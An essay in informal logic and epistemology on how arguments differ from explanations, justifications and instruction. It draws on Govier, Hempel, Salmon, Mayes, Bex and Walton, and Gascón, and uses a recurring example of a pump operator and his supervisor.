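Informal logicians usually call a passage an argument if it supports a claim that someone still doubts, and an explanation if it accounts for something people already accept. By this test, the pump sentence is an argument to the doubter in the control room and an explanation to the man beside the pump, who can hear that it has stopped.

Randolph Mayes writes in *Argument and Explanation*, a text for his students at Sacramento State University, that we use an argument to answer "How do you know?" and an explanation to answer "Why is that so?" He adds that no keyword reliably separates them. Trudy Govier gives an example in *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* (first published in 1987; the 8 is a chapter number). A woman ate as usual one summer but exercised much more, and "thus" lost a lot of weight. "Thus" normally introduces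 the conclusion of an argument, but here it introduces the fact that the exercise explains.

Govier also observes that certainty usually passes from premises to conclusion in an argument, but from the fact being explained to its explanation in an explanation. She quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that a proof has to start from premises people already believe, because otherwise it has no conviction to pass on. An explanation can start from a guess. Suppose the man beside the pump hears for the first time that it may have overheated. Overheating would account for the silence, so he comes to believe that it happened. This step from an accepted fact to its cause is an argument, known as inference to the best explanation. Its premise is that the pump has stopped, and its conclusion is that the pump overheated.

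The test has exceptions. People sometimes argue for things that nobody doubts, as philosophers do when they try to prove that physical objects exist outside the mind. Govier still counts these as arguments, because they show how to answer a doubt if one came up. People also explain things that haven't happened. For example, someone might explain how women could come to commit as much crime as men by suggesting that more of them would have jobs and families to support.

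Some passages are both arguments and explanations. Govier discusses a 1971 report on American cable television, which said that the public could still choose how the industry developed. It gave several reasons, including that powerful vested interests hadn't yet taken hold. A reader who doubted the conclusion could take these reasons as evidence. Once convinced, she could use the same reasons to understand why the conclusion was true.

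When the audience is mixed, the same sentence can be an argument for one listener and an explanation for another, without anyone changing their mind. If the doubter and the man beside the pump are on the same phone call, an operator who says the sentence once argues to the doubter and explains to the man beside the pump. Dufour (2017), in *Argument or Explanation*, describes a speaker in a similar position and treats her as a difficulty for the test. She is a difficulty for anyone who wants every passage to be exactly one or the other, but the classification can depend on the listener, just as whether a town is near depends on where the traveller is.

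### Hempel's laws and the flagpole

It would be convenient to find the difference in the statements themselves, without having to ask what listeners accept. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out conditions for a good scientific explanation. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014), a conference paper that shares its title with Govier's chapter but argues against her, quotes the four conditions:

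- The description of the event follows logically from the explaining statements.
- The explaining statements include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explaining statements.
- The explaining statements are true.

On this model, a good explanation is a sound argument that contains a law, as the heated metal example contains the law that all metals expand when heated. Hempel and Oppenheim added that someone could have used the same statements to predict the event by putting them together in time. A person who derives the expansion is predicting it if they do so beforehand and explaining it if they do so afterwards. The derivation is the same either way, so we can't tell from its structure whether the speaker is predicting or explaining.

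A flagpole makes more trouble for the model. Suppose that a pole 9 metres tall stands on level ground and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. The tangent of that angle is about 0.75. Because light travels in straight lines, we can calculate the shadow from the height, or the height from the shadow:

shadow = height ÷ 0.75 = 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 metres

height = shadow × 0.75 = 12 × 0.75 = 9 metres

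Both derivations use the same law and the same angle, and both meet the four conditions, but only calculating the shadow's length explains anything. The shadow is 12 metres long because the pole blocks the light, whereas the pole is 9 metres tall because somebody made it that length. Calculating the pole's height is still a good argument, and a surveyor who couldn't climb the pole might well use it.

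A barometer raises the same problem, since a falling barometer is a sign of a storm but doesn't cause one. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* mentions both the shadow and the barometer, and tentatively suggests that a law about things that merely occur together can justify a prediction without explaining what happens. That would solve the problem in both cases, but we would have to sort laws by whether they describe causes, and we can't tell that from the form of a derivation.

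### Causes that leave their effects unlikely

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, thought causation was the basic idea behind explanation, and argued that explanations are not arguments. In one of two Salmon cases that Govier retells, a doctor predicts that a girl called Susan will catch the measles, and doctors are almost always right about this. That gives us a good argument that Susan will catch the measles, but it doesn't explain why she will, because the doctor's prediction doesn't cause the illness.

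In the other, a man receives a dose of radiation after which fewer than 5% of people develop leukaemia. Some years later he develops it, and the radiation explains why. Before he fell ill, though, the dose would have been a very poor argument that he would develop leukaemia, because there was a better than 95% chance that he wouldn't.

Michael Scriven's example of a syphilis patient who gets paresis has the same form, except that *only* people with syphilis get paresis. So we can validly conclude from the paresis that the man had syphilis, but we could hardly have argued from the syphilis that he would get paresis. The good argument goes from the effect to the cause, which is the reverse of the explanation.

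If these are good explanations, Hempel and Oppenheim were wrong to say that a good explanation could have served as a prediction. They had already considered such cases and thought the explanations incomplete. Their example, which *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* quotes, is a car that overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the tyre and the speed alone, so in their view these facts only point towards a full explanation. By the same reasoning, we won't have explained the man's paresis until we know why he got it when most syphilis patients don't. The philosopher D. H. Mellor took a middle position, holding that a cause which raises the probability of an effect gives *an* explanatory reason, but that the explanation is good only if the probability is close to 1.

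It is more reasonable to demand a complete explanation for the tyre than for the radiation, because investigators can find out about the road surface and the driver's reactions. Which cells the radiation damages may be partly a matter of chance, and in that case there is no fuller explanation. The dose still explains why this man got leukaemia, but not why he got it when a colleague with the same dose didn't.

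### Whether one standard is enough

Stephen Thomas disagreed with Salmon and taught students to call explanations arguments. According to Govier, he pointed out that many passages both argue and explain on a single reading. To separate the two, a student has to know what the writer and the readers believed. A textbook extract seldom reveals this, and Thomas thought that the scope of logic shouldn't depend on it. He also held that arguments and explanations both contain reasoning, which we can judge by asking how well the reasons support the conclusion. If he was right, we don't need to classify a passage before assessing it.

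Govier accepts a good deal of this. In one of Thomas's sets of 37 exercises, she counted nine passages that could be analysed as both argument and explanation. But she denies that the same standard can be used to judge both, and to show this she needs passages that are good arguments but bad explanations, or the reverse.

Many good arguments don't explain their conclusions. For example, "Jones is fat, a Liberal and a bachelor, so there are fat Liberal bachelors" is valid, but it doesn't explain why there are any. Fossil shells in Alberta are good evidence that a sea once covered the land, but they don't explain why the sea was there, because shells there today can't have caused a sea millions of years ago.

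Explanations that make bad arguments are better evidence for the distinction than arguments that don't explain, since nobody has seriously claimed that every argument explains its conclusion. Govier's example is that Smith is a communist sympathiser and Cuba is a communist state, so Smith's account of conditions in Cuba is biased. As an argument, this is a personal attack on Smith that doesn't address what he wrote. But if we already know that his account is biased, his sympathies may well explain why.

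*Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* replies that the argument isn't obviously bad. Both readings rely on an unstated premise about how sympathisers usually describe communist states. The argument and the explanation are equally good if those descriptions are usually biased, and equally bad if they aren't.

That reply assumes Hempel's position in the dispute about radiation. If most sympathisers report accurately, and Smith was unusual in letting his sympathies keep him away from the prisons, then the argument is weak but the explanation is correct. So Govier's example works only if a cause can explain an effect that it didn't make likely. The 2014 paper acknowledges that any good explanation that isn't also a good argument would have to involve such a cause.

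### Different acts or different things

In 2013 the philosopher Matthew McKeon looked for a good reason to deny that explanations are arguments, and decided that there wasn't one. He took two proposals seriously. One appeals to structure:

1. In an argument, someone offers the premises as evidence for the conclusion.
2. In an explanation, nobody offers the explaining statements as evidence for the explained fact.
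3. So no explanation is an argument.

McKeon disputes the support for step 2. Govier says that premises pass certainty on to a conclusion, which explaining statements don't do if the listeners are already certain of the fact. McKeon imagines Beth, who is certain that her husband is innocent and then acquires evidence of it. The evidence supports his innocence, but it can't pass on any certainty, since she was certain before. If real evidence can lack this feature, its absence from an explanation doesn't show that the explaining statements aren't evidence. He also rejects the appeal to different standards, because two things can belong to one kind and still have to meet different standards. (We judge sprinters and marathon runners differently, and both are runners.)

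The other proposal appeals to purpose:

1. The purpose of an argument is to persuade people rationally of its conclusion.
2. An explanation doesn't have this purpose, because its audience already accepts the fact.
3. So no explanation is an argument.

The dispute here is about step 1, since people also use arguments to inquire into things without trying to persuade anyone. Pinto later broadened the purpose, requiring only that an arguer show a reason for doing something, which could include believing, doubting or hoping. Dufour reports that McKeon asks why understanding shouldn't count too, since someone who explains a fact invites her listeners to understand it. So a purpose broad enough to cover every argument seems to cover explanations as well.

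McKeon accepts that arguing and explaining are different speech acts, but he doubts that people put forward different kinds of thing when they perform them. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* finds a gap in his case, because he assumes that only a difference in structure could make them different kinds of thing. Arguments and explanations might have the same structure and still be judged by different standards. But the paper comes close to McKeon's view, concluding that Govier has shown only a difference between the acts.

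As part of its case, the paper replies to Tziporah Kasachkoff, who had written that a proof is beside the point if the audience already knows the conclusion, and had counted this against the proof. The paper answers that a person who proves Pythagoras's theorem to someone who already knows it has wasted her time, but her proof is just as good. It doesn't claim to have shown that arguments and explanations themselves are no different, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say they differ.

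The reply to Kasachkoff is fair, but it does not cover the flagpole, because whether the shadow explains the height does not depend on anyone's beliefs or intentions. Suppose a listener accepts that the pole is 9 metres tall and sincerely wants to know why, and a speaker sincerely tries to explain it. "Because its shadow is 12 metres long" would still be the wrong answer. So at least one standard for explanations applies to what the speaker says, not to the act of saying it.

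Whether to call explanations a kind of argument is therefore partly a choice of label. Hitchcock's definition doesn't require an argument to be good, so it could count the radiation case as a poor argument. We would still need another standard by which it is a good explanation.

### Evidence and causes

Mayes (2010), in *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning*, defines the distinction partly in terms of causes. In both argument and explanation, someone gives a reason for a conclusion, and his teaching text calls any such combination a *rationale*. In an argument the reason is evidence for a doubted conclusion, while in an explanation it is a cause of an accepted one. For example, a dog's refusal to put any weight on its leg is evidence that the leg is broken, while being hit by a car is a cause of the break.

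Without context, we may not know which statement is the conclusion. Someone who says "The dog's leg is broken. A car hit it" might be explaining the broken leg, or might be citing it as evidence that a car hit the dog. Alfino's *The Theory of Rationales*, a short guide to Mayes's account, makes the same point with the statements that Spot is scared of the mailman and that the mailman terrorizes Spot. Owners who already suspect the mailman of cruelty will treat Spot's fear as evidence, while owners worried about Spot's nerves will treat the mailman's behaviour as a possible cause.

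Mayes insists that we separate evidence from causes when we analyse a passage. Suppose a parent says that the baby has been crying all day because she is sick, that her temperature is 103°F, and that she must have some kind of infection. The infection makes her sick, and being sick makes her cry. If we put the temperature at the start of this causal chain, we make the fever the cause of the infection, but the parent meant it as evidence. So the parent has given an explanation of the crying and a separate argument that the baby has an infection.

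People who don't distinguish arguments from explanations are easier to mislead. In another of Mayes's examples, a writer says that raising the minimum wage hurts the poor, because employers protect their profits by dismissing some of their lowest-paid staff and making the rest work harder. Readers with no view on the subject may be convinced, but the writer has taken the harm for granted and described how it comes about. Mayes suggests calling this the "Fallacy of the Convincing Explanation". An argument would normally include data on what happened to low-paid jobs when the wage went up.

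He is a little hard on these readers, because employers' motive for dismissing people is some reason to expect dismissals. But it is a weak reason, and a reader who finds the story clear can easily forget that nobody has checked whether the dismissals happened.

Evidence can also fail to convince people until they have an explanation. Mayes imagines a passage about studies that link diet drinks to weight gain. The finding is hard to believe, and a reader may suspect that the studies are flawed. Then the writer suggests that people who choose diet drinks feel entitled to bigger helpings of food. According to Mayes, this explanation adds no evidence that the drinks fail to prevent obesity, and it may be wrong. But it lets the reader make sense of the result, so she no longer has to choose between the studies and what she knows about calories.

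### Who decides what is in doubt

Mayes classifies a rationale by what its writer assumes. Suppose someone writes that poverty is rising worldwide because the global economy has made it impossible for countries to provide stable working conditions. A reader who knows that poverty has been falling will want evidence that it is rising. Mayes still classifies the sentence as an explanation, even though poverty isn't rising, because the writer takes the rise for granted.

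Dufour asks why the author should decide whether a text is an argument or an explanation. Dufour is certain of Pythagoras's theorem, but his son can't believe it and says that such a property would be a miracle. If the speaker's own certainty settles the matter, the classical proof is an explanation, however much the son doubts it. Whether someone argues or explains then depends on temperament: "skeptics argue, dogmatics explain." Mayes partly answers this by saying that a speaker who thinks others don't yet accept the conclusion is arguing. But on his view, a father who hadn't noticed his son's doubts would still be explaining.

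We could let the majority decide instead. One of Thomas's passages says that natural disasters are comforting because they remind us that we are powerless. Govier thought this couldn't be a good explanation, since few people would agree that disasters are comforting. Dufour replies that it isn't clear which people to count, and that majorities can be wrong. We may also have no way to find out what the majority thought. Even after historical research, we might not know whether most people in 1971 believed the future of cable television was still open.

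Letting anybody decide is no better. If one possible doubter makes a rationale an argument and one possible believer makes it an explanation, then every rationale is both, because someone could doubt any claim, even Pythagoras's theorem, and someone could believe it.

Dufour also found a case in which the reader neither doubts nor accepts the conclusion. A booklet that introduces proteins to primary school children says that the proteins in a crystal all lie in the same direction, and "therefore" all send the same signal to a detector. Dufour could see that the first statement was given as a reason for the second, but he had no opinion about either, so he couldn't say whether the passage was an argument or an explanation. In an introduction that she added to her chapter in 2018, Govier accepts that the answer should be "neither" for people who neither agree nor disagree.

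These cases are evidence against the view that each passage has one correct classification. They are less of a problem if we always say *for whom* the passage is an argument or an explanation. The proof is an argument for the son, and it might be an explanation for a sister who accepts the theorem and wonders why it holds. What the father intended and whether he misjudged his audience are separate questions. We can't classify the booklet until we know something about the child reading it.

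### Reading the preceding dialogue

One way to find out what a listener accepts is to look at what she has already said. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, use the conversation around a passage to classify it. They describe a game in which two players take turns. Each player is committed to whatever he or she has claimed or conceded and not taken back. The rules include these:

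- Players may argue only for a statement to which they are committed and the other player isn't.
- Players may explain only a statement to which both are committed.
- A player who faces a challenge must give an argument or retract the statement.
- A player who faces a request for an explanation must give one or admit that he can't.

Under these rules, "Why?" can be either a challenge or a request for an explanation. If the operator says the pump is off and the doubter asks why before agreeing that it is, she is challenging him, and his answer about the temperature is an argument. If she replies, "All right, it's off, but why?", she has conceded that the pump is off and is asking for an explanation. He can mention the temperature again, this time as the cause. His argument succeeds if she concedes that the pump is off, and his explanation succeeds if she says she understands.

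Whether we classify a passage as an argument or an explanation affects how we assess circular reasoning. In Bex and Walton's example, Allen says that a town's old warehouses are architecturally valuable because they give the town its distinctive character. Beth agrees that they do, but asks why. Allen answers that they are architecturally valuable. If he were arguing both times, he would be begging the question, because he would be using each claim to prove the other. But Beth had already accepted that the warehouses give the town its character, so his second statement is an explanation, and the circle is harmless. Someone who argues from paresis to syphilis and then uses the syphilis to explain the paresis is reasoning in the same kind of circle.

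The method works only as well as the record of the conversation. Earlier in the dialogue, Beth had asked why the warehouses were so valuable without saying whether she agreed that they were, so her question could have been a challenge or a request for an explanation. Bex and Walton would ask her which she meant, but they admit that this is impossible with short printed passages, where we have to rely on the text and its context. Dufour similarly observes that Thomas's hard cases all come from books, where a reader can't ask the writer what he is doing. The game also has only two players, so a phone call with three people would need a separate record for each listener.

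A listener can say that she understands an explanation even if it is false. Bex and Walton describe understanding as fitting events into a familiar pattern. For example, a man in a restaurant orders a hamburger, then takes off his trousers and offers them to the waiter. This makes no sense until we hear that the waiter spilled hot soup on him. The spill makes the story coherent, but it may not have happened. Bex and Walton therefore also let the listener examine an explanation, using arguments for and against its parts. In their example of the space shuttle Challenger, one explanation of the explosion is that cold weather made the rubber seals in the booster rockets brittle. They treat the engineers' testimony as an argument for this part of the story.

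### What a good explanation has to get right

In *Why the Difference between Explanation and Argument Matters to Science Education*, Brigandt distinguishes arguments from explanations by the standards each has to meet. He warns that a focus on evidence in the classroom can obscure what makes an explanation explanatory. For example, a pupil might prove by careful measurement that a metal rod got longer without knowing why it did.

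A good argument needs premises that give people reason to accept its conclusion, but they don't have to describe what caused the event or fact it states. Fossil shells, shadows and doctors' predictions can all serve as evidence. A good explanation, by contrast, has to cite what produced the event.

An argument can fail as an explanation even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the pump has reached 88 degrees when an electrician cuts its power by mistake. It stops, but with no water moving through it, it keeps heating for another minute and reaches 93. Suppose also that every pump of this kind that has passed 90 is off. It follows that this pump is off. The argument is sound, and it also meets Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions, but the pump stopped because the electrician cut its power, not because of the heat.

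Checking the argument wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. An investigator would have to find out whether the pump stopped before or after it passed 90. Someone who only wants to know whether the pump is off can ignore that question, but someone who wants to keep it from stopping again needs the answer, since she might otherwise waste money on a better cooling system.

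The same difference arises when people give reasons for what they believe. In one of Govier's examples, a man says he believes in God because he learned religion at his mother's knee. This is a plausible explanation of his belief, since people often keep the beliefs they grew up with. As an argument that God exists, it needs the premise that most of what people learn at their mother's knee is true, a premise Govier considers almost certainly false.

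*Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* observes that someone who gives his reasons for thinking something is true also explains why he thinks so. That holds only if he gives the reasons that actually led him to think it. The operator found out from the silence in the hall that the pump was off, so if the supervisor on the telephone had asked him how he found out, "from the log" would have been false.

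## Telling an argument from a justification and from instruction

"Justification" can mean a good reason that someone has, a good reason that someone's belief rests on, or a reason that someone states to other people. One reason is usually all three, but not always. For example, the temperature log gave the operator a good reason to believe that the pump was off, but his belief didn't rest on it.

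Suppose a man is on trial for a burglary he committed. His fingerprints were on the safe, two neighbours saw him climb out of the window, and the police found the stolen watches in his car. One juror votes to convict because the man is a foreigner, and would have voted the same way on much thinner evidence. When the other jurors ask for his reasons, he cites the fingerprints.

The prejudiced juror has good reasons to believe that the defendant is guilty, since he heard the same evidence as everyone else. Epistemologists call this *propositional* justification, as Silva and Oliveira explain in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, and a person can have it without holding the belief. A juror who heard the evidence but can't bring herself to think badly of such a polite man has it too. *Doxastic* justification also requires a person to hold the belief because of those good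 reasons. The prejudiced juror doesn't, even though his belief is true. When he cites the fingerprints, he gives a justification in a third sense, by stating reasons to others. Those reasons are good, and a colleague who missed that part of the trial could form a justified belief by listening to him.

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done very well in a course and have equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A because of the evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes so. Anna's belief seems better, even though her evidence is no stronger.

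It isn't clear whether the juror's prejudice makes the verdict wrong. Ho quotes several writers who tie a guilty verdict to rational belief in guilt, but their wording differs on this point. Ross requires that it *would* be rational to believe in guilt on the admissible evidence, and here it would be. Nelkin says a justified verdict depends on "the rational belief" that the person is culpable, which might mean that somebody must hold the belief rationally. Either way, the other jurors have reason to worry, because the same prejudice could lead this juror to vote to convict an innocent foreign defendant.

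### What it is to hold a belief for a reason

The juror's case lacks what philosophers call the *basing relation*, which holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. The reason can be a bad one, as when Bobby, in *Epistemic Reasons II*, thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. Jessie, in the same paper, has beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The lesion is a reason *why* she has them, but she has no reasons of her own for them.

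Most accounts of basing are causal. On the simplest, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced the belief or now sustains it. This gives the right result for the juror, whose belief came from his prejudice. But it also counts some causes that aren't the person's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so.

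Kevin McCain excludes Plantinga's case by counting only direct causes. The belief about Sylvia causes the belief about the sore leg only through the spilled tea, so the second belief isn't based on the first. But this rule also excludes longer chains of good reasoning. If an operator infers from the gauge that the temperature passed 90, and from the temperature that the pump is off, then on McCain's account his belief that the pump is off isn't based on the gauge reading. McCain accepts this and says that the belief still *depends* on the reading. Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief, and that it do so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Nobody thinks that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg, so Ye's account also excludes Plantinga's case, but it allows the operator's belief about the pump to be based on the gauge reading.

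Keith Lehrer attacked all causal accounts with the example of a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads in his cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he trusts the cards completely. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and he sees that it does. But he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him. Only the cards cause his belief. Lehrer thinks the reasoning can still give him knowledge, in which case a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it.

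Alvin Goldman found the lawyer example unconvincing, and the juror's case suggests that he was right. The lawyer and the juror each hold a true belief that has a bad cause, and each can recite good evidence for it. If the lawyer's evidence gives him knowledge, it is hard to see what is wrong with the juror's belief.

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer with a counterfactual account, in which a belief also rests on a reason that *would* have caused it if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still had both the reason and the belief. This seems to count the juror's belief as resting on the fingerprints too, since without his prejudice they would presumably have convinced him, as they convinced everyone else. Joseph Tolliver raised a different problem. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long each swing takes, so her belief about the swing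 time rests on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the swing time would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief about the length also rests on her belief about the swing time.

On non-causal accounts, known as *doxastic*, a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person believes that it is a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of what a good reason is. It also gives the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It doesn't follow that his belief about what he had for breakfast rests on his belief in God. Keith Korcz accepts either a suitable cause or a suitable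 belief about the reason. To rule out cases like Ezekiel's, he requires that the belief about the reason come from the two things it connects, the reason and the other belief, and not from a cult leader. Critics object that he doesn't explain why two such different conditions belong together.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further accounts. One appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. It doesn't distinguish the juror from an honest one, because both would say "fingerprints". The other, a simple doxastic account, doesn't distinguish them either, because the juror sincerely thinks that fingerprints are good evidence.

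The other is *dispositional*. A belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. One could test this by telling the jurors that the laboratory mixed up the samples, that the neighbours were looking at a different house, and that the watches belonged to the defendant's brother. The honest jurors will change their minds, but the prejudiced one won't. The test has to discredit all the evidence at once, because someone with two reasons, each sufficient alone, will keep her belief when she loses one of them, even if it rested on both. The encyclopedia compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four or the one.

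All of these accounts have counterexamples, but the juror example gives some reason to prefer accounts based on what the belief responds to over those based on what the believer says or thinks about it.

### Reasons for an act

A similar distinction applies to actions. A *favouring* reason (philosophers usually say "normative") counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is a reason somebody acted on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be her reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company makes low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it wouldn't be her reason for introducing it.

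Some reasons *explain* an act without favouring it or having motivated it. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so what moved him is not a fact. The fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing, but it didn't motivate him, because he was thinking about her rather than his own beliefs.

If the gauge was faulty and the pump never got hotter than 70, the operator who stopped it is in Othello's position. He acted on the supposed fact that the temperature had passed 90. Since it hadn't, that can't have favoured stopping the pump, and the explanation of his act is that he believed the gauge. But the gauge did show 93, which was a good reason to stop the pump when he had no other gauge to go by. If his supervisor asks whether he was right, he should therefore say "the gauge showed 93" rather than "it passed 90".

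Her question is a problem for the usual test for telling arguments from explanations, which is whether the audience doubts or accepts the claim. Gascón (2023), in *Tras la diferencia entre argumentación y explicación*, points out that someone who justifies a past act and someone who explains it both take for granted that the act took place. Nobody doubts that the operator stopped the pump, so if we apply the test to that statement, his justification counts as an explanation. Gascón thinks a test based on purpose is more promising, since we could check whether the speaker means to show that the act was right. But the authors who use such a test write about establishing that a claim is true. He found only one author, Hubert Marraud, who mentions motives when drawing the distinction, and Marraud then falls back on the test of doubt.

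Gascón's example is a 2018 newspaper column titled "Why we men rape". The columnist pointed to the economic insecurity of less educated men and to the growing share of women in classrooms and workplaces. Some readers accused him of justifying rape, while others said he was only trying to explain it. Both groups accepted that men commit rape, so asking what was in doubt doesn't settle their disagreement. Gascón observes that the column can't be describing motivating reasons, since no man considers such factors and decides to rape because of them. He leans towards reading it as a deficient explanation, because it would be even worse as a justification, but admits he has no theory that settles the question.

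The test of doubt can be revised to fit the pump case. The supervisor accepts that the operator stopped the pump but doubts that he was *right* to, and he is giving her an argument that he was. The revision helps less with the column, because the columnist never says that anyone was right to do anything. Readers disagreed about whether the column implied this, and to settle that they would have to know what the columnist meant.

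### What is wrong with rationalisation

Now suppose the gauge works and the pump has reached 93, but the operator stops it because the noise is giving him a headache. He notices the reading afterwards. When the supervisor asks, he says he stopped the pump because it had passed 90.

In a *rationalisation*, a person offers reasons for a belief or act that are not his actual reasons for it. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, takes a fuller definition from Robert Audi: a purported account of one's own action that gives one or more reasons for it, represents it as at least initially rational given those reasons, and doesn't explain why one did it. For instance, a man who avoids peppers because he dislikes them says that he avoids them because they are bad for his health.

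The operator's reason is true, and it is a good reason to stop the pump. An argument that he was right to stop it, with the temperature as its premise, would be sound. Only his claim to have acted on that reason is false. If the supervisor just wants to know whether the pump should be off, the false claim does her no harm, but if she is deciding whether to leave him in charge overnight, it misleads her badly, because he may well let a quiet pump overheat.

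If he had said, "I stopped it because of the noise, but it's just as well, because it had passed 90," he would have given the same justification without the falsehood. Gascón similarly describes a woman who no longer remembers why she chose her career but argues that it was a good choice, citing the job prospects and her own character. Her argument is unobjectionable because she doesn't pretend that these were her reasons at the time.

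People who rationalise needn't be lying. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pairs on the right. When asked why, most of them promptly mentioned the knit, weave or workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, the participants denied that it had mattered. People also report influences that didn't exist. In another study, the researchers asked people to predict how strong an electric shock they would take, and assured some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance made no difference to the predictions, but most who heard it said that it had. Wilson concluded from several such studies that people identify the causes of their own responses about as accurately as strangers do.

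Gascón infers that we shouldn't give much weight to motives when we assess a justification. If we can't reliably identify our own motives, we can hardly require everyone's stated reasons to match theirs. He thinks we can usually assess the stated reasons directly, by asking whether they are true and whether the person treats similar cases alike. The reasons for choosing the stockings fail because they are false. Someone who says she helped a stranger out of kindness, but really did it for personal gain, will probably not help when she has nothing to gain, and her stated reasons will then look inconsistent. He allows for exceptions, such as a man who throws a punch in anger and by luck knocks his victim out of the path of a bus. The man can't justify the punch by saying that he saved a life.

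This seems right if the question is whether the act was a good one. But asking whether someone treats similar cases alike is also an indirect way to investigate their motives. The supervisor could find out whether the operator also stops hot pumps that run quietly, and she would learn more from his record than from his explanation. If she has only one decision to go on, she can't make this comparison and may have only his stated reasons, which could be true and well chosen without being the reasons he acted on.

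### A judge's written opinion

A judge's reasons can also be good even if they aren't what persuaded her. Suppose a judge hears a dispute over a lease and soon feels that the tenant should win. Over the next month she finds a clause and two earlier decisions that support the tenant, and she writes an opinion that relies on them. The landlord needs the opinion to decide whether to appeal. Other landlords may use it when they draft their leases, and later courts may apply its reasoning to other disputes. They all need to know whether the law supports the result, and learning about her initial feeling wouldn't help them.

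So she can use her opinion to give the public the reasons it is owed without claiming to describe how she decided. The complaint about the operator's answer would apply to her opinion only if she did claim to describe this, for instance by writing that she was undecided until she read the clause.

The landlord still has a legitimate interest in how the judge decided. If the tenant had bribed her, the same opinion would be just as good a statement of the law, but the landlord would have a serious grievance, because a judge owes the parties an honest decision as well as a sound opinion. The landlord can't tell from a well-argued opinion that the decision was honest.

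Having to write an opinion may still improve decisions. Gascón cites Mercier and Sperber's claim that when people's intuitions are weak or conflicting, reasoning pushes them towards the decision they can most easily justify. If that is true of judges, one who at first favoured the tenant for reasons unrelated to the law might well change her mind after searching for a month and finding nothing to support him.

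### Directions

"Instruction" can mean directions for doing something, or teaching that aims at understanding. A recipe is the clearest example of directions. Gascón (2023) sets aside explanations of how to make an apple tart because they contain a recipe and no reasons. None of the three steps in "Peel the apples, lay them on the pastry, bake for 40 minutes" supports another, so "therefore" would make no sense before the last one.

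The recipe isn't an argument because it contains no statement offered in support of any of its steps. It could contain imperatives and still be an argument, at least if Hitchcock is right that a command can be a conclusion. The order of the steps also matters, since a cook who bakes the pastry before laying the apples on it has followed a different recipe, whereas we can swap the premises of an argument without changing the argument.

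A recipe for a tart implies that anyone who follows it will end up with a tart, but it gives no reason to believe this. Most cooks rely on the author's reputation or on having made the tart before. The natural way to criticise a recipe is to say that it doesn't work, and it would be a mistake to call it invalid, because it isn't an argument.

Many directions come with reasons. A trainee who is told to shut pumps off at 90 degrees has learned a rule. If his instructor adds that the seals soften above that temperature, the trainee also has an argument for following the rule, and he can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. He might ask, for example, whether the limit applies to a pump with metal seals.

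### Teaching, proof and indoctrination

Blair noted that a teacher can use arguments to help her pupils understand a theory. The teacher need not be trying to persuade them of it, and the lesson succeeds if they understand it, even if they still reject it.

A textbook proof of Pythagoras's theorem can persuade a pupil who doubts the theorem, if she follows the steps and finds no gap. A pupil who already accepts the theorem because the teacher said so doesn't need persuading, but the proof can still teach him how the theorem follows from simpler results. It may teach the doubter this as well as persuade her. Someone who memorises the steps for an examination may be neither persuaded nor taught.

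After the lesson, the pupil who trusted the teacher may have a new basis for a belief he already held. On the dispositional account, we could check by having the teacher say that the theorem is false after all. If the pupil replies that it can't be and points to the proof, he no longer believes the theorem only because she said it was true. The memoriser would probably accept the correction.

The same difference separates teaching from indoctrination. Ezekiel's cult leader could give him nothing but true beliefs, with an excellent reason to recite for each, and Ezekiel would still believe them only because the leader said so. In a book that Gascón quotes, the philosopher Harvey Siegel treats critical thinking as an educational ideal and describes a critical thinker as someone "appropriately moved by reasons". If education is meant to produce such people, a teacher must do more than supply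 correct conclusions with reasons attached. She must give her pupils reasons they can understand and check for mistakes, and let them say so without punishment when they think they have found one.

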